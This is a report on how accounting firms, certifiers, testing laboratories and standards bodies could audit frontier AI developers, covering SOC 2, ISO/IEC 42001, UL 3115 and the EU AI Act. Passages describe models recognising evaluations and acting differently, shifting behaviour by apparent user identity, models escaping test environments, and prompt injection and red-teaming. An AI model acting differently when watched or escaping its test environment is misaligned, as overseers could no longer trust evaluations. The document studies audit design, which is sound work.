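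Accountants already rely on actuaries to estimate pension costs and on geologists to estimate oil reserves. Those professions have recognised qualifications, and an accountant without their expertise can still compare their past estimates with the pensions later paid or the oil later extracted. Experts on dangerous AI capabilities have no such record, because the catastrophes they assess have not happened, and an expert who judged a system safe may have been right only by luck. An accounting firm would therefore have to choose its expert largely on reputation. The pool of experts is also small, and, as Malackowski and Malackowski noted, many of the best qualified have research ties to the developers.

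A firm that keeps responsibility for an audit also keeps the liability. *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) reports that the firms could face large liabilities if a product failed after they had vouched for it. In the same article, Pragasen Morgan, EY's technology risk leader in the UK, said none of the Big Four was yet ready to give complete assurance over an AI model. His reason was that models keep taking in data and so don't always react in the same way. This is only partly right for today's large language models, whose weights usually stay fixed between releases. But their answers vary between attempts, and developers often change the software around them, so his caution still seems justified. The firms have launched more services since he spoke in June 2025, but these don't remove the liability.

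A careful firm would probably propose a narrower claim: "Before launch, we ran the weapons tests listed in our framework on this model and reported the results accurately." Accountants could trace the test records, and engineers on their team could repeat a sample of the tests, as in an AAL-2 audit. An opinion on this claim would come close to what the Illinois act requires. But readers could mistake the opinion for an endorsement of the model, especially if it came from a Big Four firm. Desai saw the same danger in narrow evaluations. The firm can explain the limits of its work in the report, but the developer could leave them out of its press release.

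### What Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC sell

All four firms now offer some form of AI assurance. PwC launched Assurance for AI in June 2025, whose teams assess a client's governance, data sources, and the design and effectiveness of its own monitoring and testing. KPMG followed in September 2025. *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* (Bramwell, 2025) describes services that include hands-on statistical testing of AI systems, validation of models for accuracy and regulatory compliance, and formal assurance against existing frameworks such as FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services.

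EY has been adapting its existing reports on technology controls and adding assurance services that cover an AI system from development to retirement. Richard Jackson, who leads EY's AI assurance work, says in Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* that auditors have to add to the published frameworks, either on their own or with help from software developers, because an AI system that books a holiday needs far less precision than one that performs heart surgery. Deloitte expanded its service most recently, in August 2026. Umesh (2026) reports in *Deloitte rolls out new AI controls and assurance offering for enterprise use* that the service combines advice with assurance and helps organisations set up AI governance.

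Selling both advice and independent opinions as "assurance" makes the word less informative. A firm that designed a client's AI governance can't also give an independent opinion on it, because of the kind of conflict of interest that critics blamed for Arthur Andersen's failures as Enron's auditor when it was also Enron's consultant. The firm can sell advice to one company and an independent opinion to another, but a customer who hears that a supplier "uses Deloitte's AI assurance service" can't tell which of the two the supplier bought. Kissin found that some of what the wider market called assurance was light-touch advice or a check against a single law. The word also has a legal meaning in some places. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the accounting software company Caseware told the Journal of Accountancy that her company calls its own document an "evaluation report" for this reason.

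The customers for these services are mainly companies that use AI in their business or build it into a product. Kissin's examples are self-driving cars, software that detects cancer and customer service chatbots. UK government research found higher demand in finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. PwC was already checking clients' chatbots for accuracy and bias. That is close to the audit a hospital or an insurer needs, because the harms are familiar and common enough to show up in a sample of a few hundred cases, and the client usually has its own records of what went wrong.

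The launch announcements from PwC and KPMG don't mention catastrophic misuse or a frontier developer as a client. None of the Big Four firms appears to have publicly reported an audit of a frontier developer's safety practices, though this could change within weeks. A contract announced in December would show that one of them was willing to do such an audit, but it would not be clear how much of the work the firm could do until its first report.

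Carrie Kostelec, who works on AI assurance at the AICPA, expects engagements at developers to focus on how a system works, and engagements at companies that deploy AI to focus more on governance. If she is right, accountants will find the work at deploying companies, the larger market, easier because they know governance well. They would need specialists to assess how a frontier model works.

### SOC 2 and the joint certification with AIUC

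The accounting product that technology companies know best is the SOC 2 report. A business that stores its data with a cloud company wants to know whether the data are safe, but the cloud company can't let every customer inspect its servers. Instead, a licensed accounting firm examines the cloud company's controls once, and the cloud company shows the report to its customers. Jackson points out that SOC reports already cover security, the governance of software development and the competence of the people in charge of it.

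A SOC 2 report could be useful at a frontier developer because an accountant can check who has access to the model's weights, who approved that access and how quickly departing staff lose it. The report would not establish what someone could do with the weights after stealing them.

The AICPA is revising the criteria behind SOC 2. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for comments on the draft. KPMG expects the changes to streamline the criteria and update them for technologies such as AI. Clearer criteria on AI would help the many software companies that already buy a SOC 2 report every year. The revised criteria will come too late for the auditors that the accord's signatories hire in December, but possibly not for the first Illinois audits. The criteria cover controls over information systems, so a developer could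 satisfy all of them and still release a dangerous model.

In October 2026 the AICPA also announced a joint certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up with its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. The certification combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), a guide for accountants choosing AI tools. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

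The combination addresses a weakness of SOC 2, because AIUC-1 includes tests of what the AI does. In August 2026, KPMG obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for its own AI platform, aIQ Capture, after more than 900 technical tests (KPMG, 2026). The tests covered false statements, unsafe content and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI will read. If the product had passed 900 independent tests for a single kind of failure, its failure rate for that kind would be below about 1 in 300, by the rule of three. If the tests were divided equally among nine kinds of failure, the bound for each would be about 3 in 100. That may be good enough for an office tool whose mistakes a colleague can correct, but it would be far too weak for a claim about biological weapons.

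Smaller accounting firms are entering this market too. Sensiba is provisionally accredited to audit against AIUC-1 and accredited to certify companies' AI management systems. It also sells penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a client's computers. A firm like this already brings accountants and security testers together, so it may need to change less than a larger firm that keeps them in separate divisions. But like the Big Four, it has worked mostly with business software.

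### The precedent of sustainability reports

Accounting firms have expanded into a new subject before. Over the past two decades, companies began publishing figures on their emissions, water use and working conditions, and then paying outsiders to check them. Kissin describes the firms' new AI services as an attempt to repeat the profits they made from this work. The precedent is encouraging about demand for AI safety audits, but less so about accountants' share of the work or its quality.

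Demand for assurance of sustainability information grew in the United States without a general legal duty to obtain it. Of the S&P 500 companies that reported such information for 2023, 73% obtained outside assurance over at least part of it, according to a Center for Audit Quality analysis cited in the Journal of Accountancy. The centre is affiliated with the AICPA, but there is little reason to doubt the count. Investors and large customers wanted the figures, and companies were willing to pay to make them credible. Similar pressure could create a market for AI assurance among ordinary businesses well before any law requires it.

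The Journal of Accountancy reported that accounting firms' share of sustainability assurance in the United States remained low even as assurance became more common worldwide. More large US companies used audit firms in 2024, but the country still lagged behind the rest of the world. Many American companies preferred engineering and environmental consultancies, which could measure a factory's emissions as well as check the paperwork. AI developers may similarly prefer laboratories that can test a model, a service that an accounting firm would have to buy from others.

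The quality of the work is harder to establish. The 73% counts every company that bought assurance for "at least part" of its information, which could mean a single emissions figure in a hundred-page report, so it indicates little about how much assurance each company bought. The evidence is better for financial audits. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, review a selection of audits each year and count those in which the firm gathered too little evidence to support its opinion. The board does not inspect sustainability assurance this way, and after some two decades of practice, buyers still have no comparable failure rate to help them choose between an accounting firm and a consultancy.

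The standards also arrived late. An international standard for sustainability assurance appeared in November 2024, and the AICPA proposed US sections in February 2026. RSM's *AICPA exposes drafts on sustainability and other attestation standards* says the two generally align. The AICPA was still discussing comments on its proposal in August, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*. The US sections would apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029. By then, American companies will have been buying sustainability assurance for many years under general standards alone.

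Accountants could start on AI safety in the same way, without waiting for a special standard, and the first Illinois audits will probably take place before one exists. The lack of a special standard did less harm in sustainability, because a tonne of carbon dioxide means the same thing in every company's report and engineers had agreed on how to measure it. There is no such unit for "serious help to a weapon-maker", so an accounting firm that audits a frontier developer under the general standards will depend heavily on whichever laboratory or standards body can supply one.

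## What certification bodies, testing laboratories and standards bodies can offer

Three kinds of organisation usually supply the criteria and measurements that an accounting firm lacks. Standards bodies write criteria, testing laboratories take measurements, and certification bodies judge a product or an organisation against the criteria. For an electric kettle, a standards committee decides how hot the handle may get, a laboratory measures the handle's temperature, and a certification body issues a certificate if the temperature is within the limit.

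To establish whether a kettle is safe, a standards committee must agree on how hot the handle can get, and a laboratory must be able to measure its temperature reliably. For AI, certification of companies' management has developed faster than measurement of what their models do. Certification bodies can therefore answer some questions about an AI company, but not the ones that matter most at a frontier developer.

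### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certifiers

The main international standard for certifying an AI company is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It covers an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control the AI it builds or uses. The company has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide how to address them, keep records, audit itself and correct its mistakes. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any of them out. Because the standard is meant for law firms that use a chatbot as well as for frontier developers, it does not set a threshold that a model must meet.

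A certifier first reads the documents that describe a company's management system, then visits to see whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifier returns at least once a year to check that the system still works.

Customers can rely on a certificate only if somebody has checked the certifier. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, describe how this works in the EU, where a single public, non-profit accreditation body in each country assesses and monitors private certifiers and laboratories. All four work for the German one, DAkkS. The accreditor applies a different standard to each kind of work:

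- ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certifiers of management systems
- ISO/IEC 17065 for certifiers of products, services and processes
- ISO/IEC 17025 for testing and calibration laboratories
- ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection bodies

Accreditation for one kind of work does not carry over to another. A firm accredited to certify against ISO/IEC 42001 has shown that it can audit a management system, but it may never have tested a model.

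Since July 2025 these certifiers have also had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006. It adds AI requirements to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, including what the certifier's staff must know about AI systems and their risks. The general rules require the audit team as a whole to have the right knowledge, so one AI specialist can support several ordinary auditors. This makes audits easier to staff when specialists are scarce, but the audit then depends heavily on one person's judgement.

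Schellman, Avani Desai's firm, went through accreditation before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* describes the process, which ran from February to September 2024. Staff from ANAB, a US accreditation body, watched Schellman audit Evisort, which makes software for managing contracts, and gave feedback over several rounds. They then watched it audit StackAware, an AI risk consultancy, and visited Schellman's office to examine its procedures. Schellman became the first certifier that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001.

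ANAB was learning too, because it had never accredited anyone for this standard. The process initially required companies to make their algorithms transparent. Desai objected that few companies would reveal proprietary information, and ANAB eventually agreed. Her objection is strong if companies would have had to publish their algorithms, but weaker if only the auditor would have seen them, since auditors routinely handle trade secrets and the algorithms could have helped them investigate bias and false statements. Either way, an applicant persuaded its accreditor to relax a requirement that the applicant's customers disliked. Some influence of this kind is unavoidable when the applicant knows more about the subject than the accreditor.

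Schellman had signed 26 contracts for ISO/IEC 42001 certification by the time of the article. One client was a large property company whose AI works out how much floor space a tenant needs. Desai said that none of the existing frameworks dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and that the firm would soon have to audit very differently.

Other firms have followed. O'Bannon (2026) reported in July that Aprio, a US accounting and advisory firm, had gained accreditation to certify organizations against an international AI governance standard. Schellman, one of the 50 largest US accounting firms, and Sensiba are also accounting firms, so certifiers in the United States are often accounting firms. In Europe, certifiers more often come from standards and inspection. BSI, Britain's national standards body, helps write standards and also sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so its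 accreditors have to check that it keeps the two activities separate.

### A valid certificate and a dangerous model

A company could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still release a dangerous model, even if nobody cheated. Suppose a developer has a policy of testing for biological risk before every launch. Its staff write 200 questions, the model gives no dangerous answers, and a committee approves the release. The certifier traces the test from the policy to the signed approval and finds that the developer followed its policy. A month after launch, an outside researcher splits a dangerous request into twenty innocent-looking steps, and the model helps with all of them.

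The certifier was right to certify the company, which had a process for managing risk and followed it. The standard lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so a reckless company with good records can conform. A certificate also covers only the parts of the business named in its scope, which may not include research models or internal tools. A developer can release several models between the certifier's annual visits.

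Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system. The certification did not prevent the four incidents in which the company's models got out of their test environments, but those incidents don't show that Schellman was wrong to grant it. A management system is supposed to help a company find and correct its failures, and Anthropic's disclosures of the incidents are some evidence that its system did.

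Certification is more useful to an ordinary business. A hospital that buys scheduling software wants to know that the supplier keeps track of its AI systems, has somebody in charge of them and responds to complaints. A certifier can check all this with methods it already uses for information security. Desai expected clients to buy the two certificates together.

A certifier that wanted to judge the model as well as the company would have to treat the model as a product and would need a laboratory to measure it.

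### What an accredited laboratory has to show

A laboratory seeks accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 for particular test methods. For each method, it needs evidence that the test measures what the client wants to know. This usually includes evidence of repeatability, meaning that the laboratory gets nearly the same result when it repeats the test under the same conditions. The laboratory must also evaluate its measurement uncertainty, so that a client can tell whether a result of 71 is really different from a limit of 70.

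Some testing laboratory practices carry over to AI fairly easily. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, but a laboratory can repeat a large set of questions and check whether the overall results agree. The laboratory has to record the model's exact version, settings, instructions and available tools, because changing any of them could affect the result.

Sampling uncertainty is also easy to calculate. Suppose a laboratory sends a model 400 different borderline requests, and the model gives substantial help with a share *p* of them. The standard error of that share is

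√(*p*(1 − *p*)/400)

If the model helps with half the requests, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points and the 95% range is about 45% to 55%. If it helps with none, the laboratory can use the rule of three instead.

Validity is much harder to establish. A laboratory can check a thermometer against melting ice, whose temperature is known, but no reference model is known to give a weapon-maker exactly "serious help". As a partial substitute, the laboratory can train a model with a deliberate flaw and see whether the test finds it. A test that misses the planted flaw will probably miss natural ones too, but finding it doesn't show that the test would find natural flaws, which might be harder to detect.

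The tests that people call AI safety tests differ widely in how well they could satisfy these requirements.

| Test | Valid for the claim? | Repeatable? | Can the laboratory state its uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of software that reads medical scans | Yes, if the scans resemble the hospital's own | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison of a hiring tool's decisions across groups | Yes, once someone has chosen a measure of fairness | Yes | Yes |
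| Fixed set of prompt injection attacks | Only for attacks of those kinds | Yes, if the system stays the same | Yes, for those attacks |
| Trial of whether a model helps novices plan a weapon | Only if the task is a fair substitute for the real thing | In principle, but at great expense | Yes, for that task |
| Red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave | It can prove that a flaw exists, but not that none does | Rarely, because it depends on the experts | No |
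| Test of whether a model would sabotage its developer | Doubtful, because the model may recognise the test | Partly | Only for behaviour in the test |

The first two tests are close to what laboratories already do, and they suit companies that deploy ordinary AI systems. The last three matter most at frontier developers. Red-teaming can be very valuable without meeting the standard, because one working attack shows that a safeguard fails. But a laboratory that found no attack could not say how likely it was that one existed.

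### Models that behave differently under test

Almost all product testing assumes that the product behaves in the laboratory as it will in use. This is a safe assumption for a kettle, which can't detect a test, but it failed for Volkswagen's diesel cars. The company had deliberately installed software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced the car's emissions only while the test lasted. An AI model can learn to respond to signs of a test even if nobody intended it to.

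Several groups have found that models can pick up these signs. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, in which leading language models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that in 96% of cases one pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behaviour in such a test can't by itself establish that a model will behave equally well outside it.

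A narrower Transluce study of August 2026, *User awareness in frontier models*, which Krywko described, measured how much a model's behaviour depends on who appears to be using it. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude models inside Claude Code, the company's programming tool, which gives the model the logged-in user's email address. They invented accounts for 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They then gave the models four kinds of task unrelated to the user's identity.

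On average the differences between well-known AI figures and ordinary Americans were small:

- The models were 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had just said they would in an ethical dilemma.
- They put their chance of solving a hard problem 1.5 points lower.
- They graded another answer 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale.

The differences were much larger for some people. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points. It also gave substantial help with borderline requests 8.1 points more often than for ordinary users. For Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of the AI industry, it gave such help 13 points less often.

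Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users across 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of the models, and in 16 the fall was statistically significant. Some older models often mentioned the user in their visible reasoning, as GLM-4.6 did in 64% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each did so in less than 2% of cases, although their behaviour still shifted. An auditor who read only the reasoning of those two models would therefore miss most of the effect.

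The study did not compare a test with real use, and it found no obviously harmful behaviour. Its results still matter to a laboratory because few testers would think to control for identity. In the example of 400 borderline requests, the laboratory reported a range of 5 points either way. A shift of 8.1 points, like the one for Askell, would fall outside that range. The laboratory would have calculated the range correctly, but it would be too narrow because it covered only sampling error. The average effects would be too small to notice in a test of that size.

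A laboratory could deal with this problem by repeating the test under several identities and reporting how much the results vary, but it can't do the same for conditions nobody has thought of. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors also need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling real interactions doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems.

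Testing a model before release and sampling its real use are both useful, since they serve different purposes. A developer needs some warning about a model before release, and only tests can provide it. Samples of real use can then show whether the tests predicted the model's behaviour. To take those samples, an auditor would need access to the developer's records of what users asked and what the model did. A laboratory that only receives a product for testing doesn't have that access.

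### What UL Solutions and the TÜV companies have built

UL Solutions, which grew out of Underwriters Laboratories, is one of the best-known names in product testing. In October 2025 it published UL 3115, a set of certification requirements for products that contain AI. According to UL Solutions, they cover robustness, reliability, transparency, privacy, fairness and security, among other subjects. The company calls UL 3115 an outline of investigation. It is not yet a formal standard, and the company can update it faster than one.

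The first two certificates followed in March 2026, one for an energy management system from Qcells and the other for Omniconn's platform for running smart buildings. UL Solutions (2026) announced them as the first certifications under its "AI Safety Testing Service" and said they confirmed trustworthy performance in mission-critical environments.

Two months later the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, gave a more modest account in UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026). He said the company currently provides its AI services entirely by reviewing documents that customers send on how they built their systems, with no physical testing. The certificate applies to one version and one use, at one point in time. Slone added that it doesn't mean the technology is free of risk.

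A document review can still be worth buying, because it may reveal that a company never tested its product on the people who will use it, or that nobody can switch it off. But the certifier has to take the customer's test results largely on trust, and a building manager who sees the UL name will probably assume that a laboratory thoroughly tested the product. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, because auditors mainly need access to people. That is an exaggeration for heating controls, which are simple enough to describe on paper, but a fair warning about frontier models.

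Several of the TÜV companies, German inspection firms best known for checking cars, set up a joint company in 2023, TÜV AI.Lab, to turn the requirements of the EU's AI Act into criteria and methods that inspectors can use. The lab also offers an online tool that helps companies work out which of the act's risk categories applies to them. This work does not by itself give the TÜV companies a way to test a frontier model. But some of them already assess medical devices and other regulated products under EU law, so they can add AI to inspections that their customers have to buy anyway.

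### Which AI systems need a notified body

The EU has made the most systematic attempt to extend the work of existing inspectors to AI. Only notified bodies may assess products for the AI Act, according to *Notification*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. To become one, a certifier or laboratory applies to an authority in its own country, which checks its competence and independence. Accreditation is the preferred way to prove technical competence. If the authority approves, it informs the European Commission and the other member states.

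Approval will apply to particular kinds of AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, introduces a list of codes for types of product, for biometric systems and for the underlying technology. A country could therefore approve a body for AI in medical devices but not for face recognition. These codes are much more precise than the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois asks for, and a US state could use similar ones.

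Fewer systems need a notified body than the phrase "high-risk" might suggest.

| Type of AI | Does a notified body assess it? | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | Yes, unless the provider fully applies approved standards or specifications and chooses to assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems for hiring, education, law enforcement and other listed uses | No, the provider assesses itself | 2 December 2027 |
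| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Often, depending on the law for that product | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | No, the Commission supervises their providers | Not applicable |

A company that sells hiring software can therefore declare that it complies with the AI Act without any outside assessment. An employer that wants an independent opinion on the software will have to ask for one, probably from an accounting firm or a certifier.

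Frontier developers have even less to do with notified bodies. Their models fall under the separate rules for general-purpose models, which rely on the code of practice and its external evaluators. If a developer builds a high-risk system on its own model and that system needs an outside assessment, the July regulation makes the Commission responsible for the assessment. So even the EU's large network of notified bodies will gain little experience with frontier models.

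Jacobs and colleagues also doubt the network's work on ordinary products. For AI inside a product, the AI Act mostly uses the assessment procedure in that product's own law, and legislators wrote many of those laws without AI in mind. A product that needs no outside assessment under its own law doesn't count as high-risk under the AI Act, even if adding AI has made it more dangerous. Some of these procedures also don't require the assessor to audit the company's quality management or check on it later. That is a serious omission for software that changes after sale, although a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

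### How many notified bodies there are

Very few bodies, if any, have been through the AI Act's own designation procedure. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that run it. By 17 June 2026 only nine of the 27 had named both this authority and a market surveillance authority, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the act. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, thinks designation might begin in early 2027 and expects bottlenecks in its own field.

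For 18 months from 27 July 2026, the July regulation allows bodies that already assess products under certain other EU laws to assess the AI in those products too, provided that an authority has already checked their independence and competence against some of the AI Act's requirements. They must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. A body that works under several product laws only has to apply once.

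This will be a practical test of the argument for using existing auditors. If inspectors of medical devices learn to assess AI competently in 18 months, other professions might too. However, the temporary period ends about six months before the rules on AI in products take effect, so early customers will mostly be manufacturers who want to prepare early. There may be too few of them to give the inspectors much practice.

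### The delayed EU standards

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard cited by the Commission in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The two organisations writing these standards, CEN and CENELEC, are private associations of national standards bodies. The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them, largely because the standards weren't ready and many countries had not set up their authorities.

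CEN-CENELEC published the first of its standards for the EU AI Act in July 2026. Its *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes this as a standard for the quality management systems of companies that provide AI systems. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's drafts on managing risk, *AI Risk Management* (2026), and on cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026. A standards catalogue lists the cybersecurity standard for publication in January 2027.

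The standard on management came first, as with ISO/IEC 42001. A notified body can now use an approved text to check whether a provider has a procedure for assessing risk, but it has only a draft for checking the quality of the assessment.

To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier round of consultation went well (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They would then leave comments from that round for the next version. The organisations called this an exceptional and temporary measure. It gets criteria to assessors sooner, but a mistake already pointed out in the comments could remain in a standard with legal effect until the revision.

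The speed makes it more important that outsiders can see who writes the standards. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards organisations work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). AI companies have good reason to help draft the standards, because they know the technology and will have to comply with the result, but they also benefit from criteria that are easy to meet.

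Late standards will also add to the work of notified bodies. A provider of biometric software can assess itself only if it fully applies approved standards or the Commission's own specifications. Makers of some other products can also assess themselves, but only if the standards they apply cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If neither the standards nor the Commission's specifications are ready when the rules take effect, these companies will all need a notified body at about the same time.

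## The skills an AI safety audit needs

An accounting firm, a certifier and a testing laboratory could each do part of an audit of a frontier developer, and which part depends on how competence is defined. A competent auditor can reach a conclusion about the developer and defend it to people who may want to challenge it, such as the developer's engineers, a regulator or another auditor. Knowing a lot about AI is not enough for this, because a machine learning researcher might find that a model fails a safety test and still be unable to say whether the failure makes the developer's published claim false.

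*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a similar requirement for auditors who examine AI research. They may use AI to learn about the work beforehand, but they must know it well enough to lead the discussion fluently and justify their opinions from their own understanding. The same rule would suit safety audits. A current model can summarise a developer's code in minutes, but an accountant who can't tell whether the summary is right can't defend a conclusion based on it.

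No single person is likely to have all the knowledge an AI safety audit needs. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) lists audit theory, knowledge of the client's industry, general IT, deep technical knowledge of AI, and ethical, cultural, legal and regulatory expertise. It concludes that teams will have to do the work.

### One audit, task by task

Suppose a frontier developer claims that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release, and that its safeguards stop people from misusing released models. Auditing those claims involves seven tasks, roughly in the order below. The ratings are rough judgements of a typical organisation of each kind, based on its usual work. Some firms will do better, especially those that already employ both accountants and penetration testers.

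| Task | Skill needed | Accounting firm | Certifier | Security-testing firm | Research evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Turning claims into criteria and knowing where the risks are | Criteria only | Criteria only | Security risks only | Model risks only |
| Interviewing staff | Asking informed follow-up questions and noticing evasion | On procedures | On procedures | On security | On research |
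| Checking governance records | Tracing decisions and finding gaps | Yes | Yes | Partly | Rarely |
| Re-running or designing capability tests | Getting a model to show everything it can do | Rarely | No | For cyberattacks | Yes |
| Judging safeguards against misuse | Attacking them as a determined user would | Rarely | No | Partly | Yes |
| Reviewing information security | Examining controls and trying to break in | Controls only | Controls only | Yes | Rarely |
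| Writing the opinion | Concluding exactly as much as the evidence supports | Yes | Yes, against a fixed standard | Reports findings | Reports findings |

Few organisations have both kinds of knowledge needed to set an audit's scope. An accountant will ask what "every model" and "misuse" mean. A research evaluator will ask for versions of the model without its safeguards, because a filter can hide a dangerous capability. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to change the scope when they find something unexpected. Certifiers have less practice at this because they agree the scope in advance.

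An auditor has to know enough about the subject to ask follow-up questions in interviews. If a researcher says that a trial found the model gave no meaningful help to weapon-makers, an accountant can record this and ask who approved the result, but someone who has run such trials would ask how many people took part and how long they had with the model. Accountants do have useful interviewing habits, such as comparing two employees' accounts of the same event and asking staff to walk them through a process from start to finish.

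*Comprehension Audits* proposes interviews that resemble an oral examination. Interviewees may use AI assistants to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer for them. If the interview doesn't happen within a set time, the auditors record the result as "Unable to Assess", so a company can't get a favourable result by repeatedly postponing a difficult interview.

Accountants and certifiers are strongest at checking governance records, such as board minutes, approval emails and decision logs. They may still need help to see what is missing. For example, a properly signed file that looks complete could contain test results for an earlier version of the model, and only someone who follows the version history would notice.

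A good engineer with access to the model and the developer's test materials can re-run a capability test, but designing one takes research skill, above all in elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model might solve 10 of 100 hacking problems when an auditor simply asks it to, and 60 when a specialist gives it better instructions and tools. An auditor who knew only the first method would greatly understate the risk.

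Even specialist evaluators can fail to get the most out of a model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) quotes Anthropic's comments on an early audit by METR. Anthropic thought it could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about METR's methods, and added that most expertise in prompting and fine-tuning was inside AI companies. Outside evaluators have had several years of practice since then, but they still get access to a new model later than its developers do, so they will probably always know less about how to get the most out of it. Accepting the developer's help would improve the test but would also give the developer some influence over the result.

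Judging an AI model's safeguards is similar to penetration testing, since both involve looking for a way past the defenses. A security tester still has to learn how people use prompts to get around a model's restrictions, and may need a biologist to judge whether the resulting answers are dangerous.

Information security has the most experienced suppliers of any audit task. Brundage and colleagues note that penetration testers and other assessors already sell their services, but worry about risks that no specialist covers. A penetration tester might check whether someone could steal the model's weights but not whether someone has poisoned its training data, and the capability testers might assume that the security team had checked the data.

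An auditor must be able to write an opinion that claims no more than the evidence supports. Brundage and colleagues give an example of an AAL-1 conclusion in which the auditor, working for three weeks through the developer's interface, found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion doesn't mean that the system is safe. Accountants learn to write this precisely, but they would need a technical colleague to explain how much "reliably" and "novel" exclude.

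### Whether an audit team must mirror the development team

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, sets the most demanding standard for an audit team. He told Krywko that if the team doesn't reflect a development role, "then that role can't be audited". He means that the team needs a specialist for each kind of role, not for each employee. An audit of a frontier developer would still need experts in training data, model training, computing hardware, safety testing, security and product design, among others.

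A bank's financial auditors don't need a counterpart for every trader, branch manager and programmer, because most of what these people do ends up in the accounts. If a trader hides a loss, the bank's records should eventually disagree with those of the firm on the other side of the trade, and the auditor can write to that firm to check. For the few items without a market price, such as complicated derivatives, the auditor can bring in a valuation specialist.

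A frontier developer has fewer cross-checks of this kind. If a researcher designs a weak test for biological risk, the mistake won't make any totals disagree, and no outside firm has a record of the correct result to compare against. Methods are also changing too fast for an auditor to look up the accepted one. In these cases Chiodo is right that only someone with similar expertise could find the mistake.

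But this isn't true of every role. An auditor can decide which roles need a counterpart by asking whether other evidence would reveal a mistake. If a release manager skips a review, the logs will show it. If an engineer does a poor job of removing dangerous biology from the training data, a capability test may show that the model still contains that information. If that test is badly designed, there may be no other evidence of the flaw, so the audit team needs its own test designer. Chiodo's rule is therefore too strict for the whole company but about right for its safety research.

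Medical regulation provides some evidence for this narrower claim. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) reports that technical specialists make up more than 70% of audit teams at the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex products such as medical devices directly. Public bodies that oversee private auditors can employ more generalists, because they mainly judge auditors and processes. The right mix depends on what the team has to conclude, so a team could be mostly generalists if it is auditing whether a developer followed its framework, but not if it is auditing whether the developer's models are dangerous.

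A full mirror team would also make leaks more likely, because each additional specialist is another outsider with information that a competitor or foreign government would want. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that access to technical information improves an audit but increases the risk of leaks.

### Where consortia and hired experts would do

According to the table, an accounting firm and a research evaluator would cover most of the work between them, and a security-testing firm could do the rest. Published research on AI audits already tends to describe mixed teams. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents and found that nearly two thirds described joint audits, with an average of three different roles per document. However, the system's own developers took part in 47% of the audits, so many of these teams were not independent.

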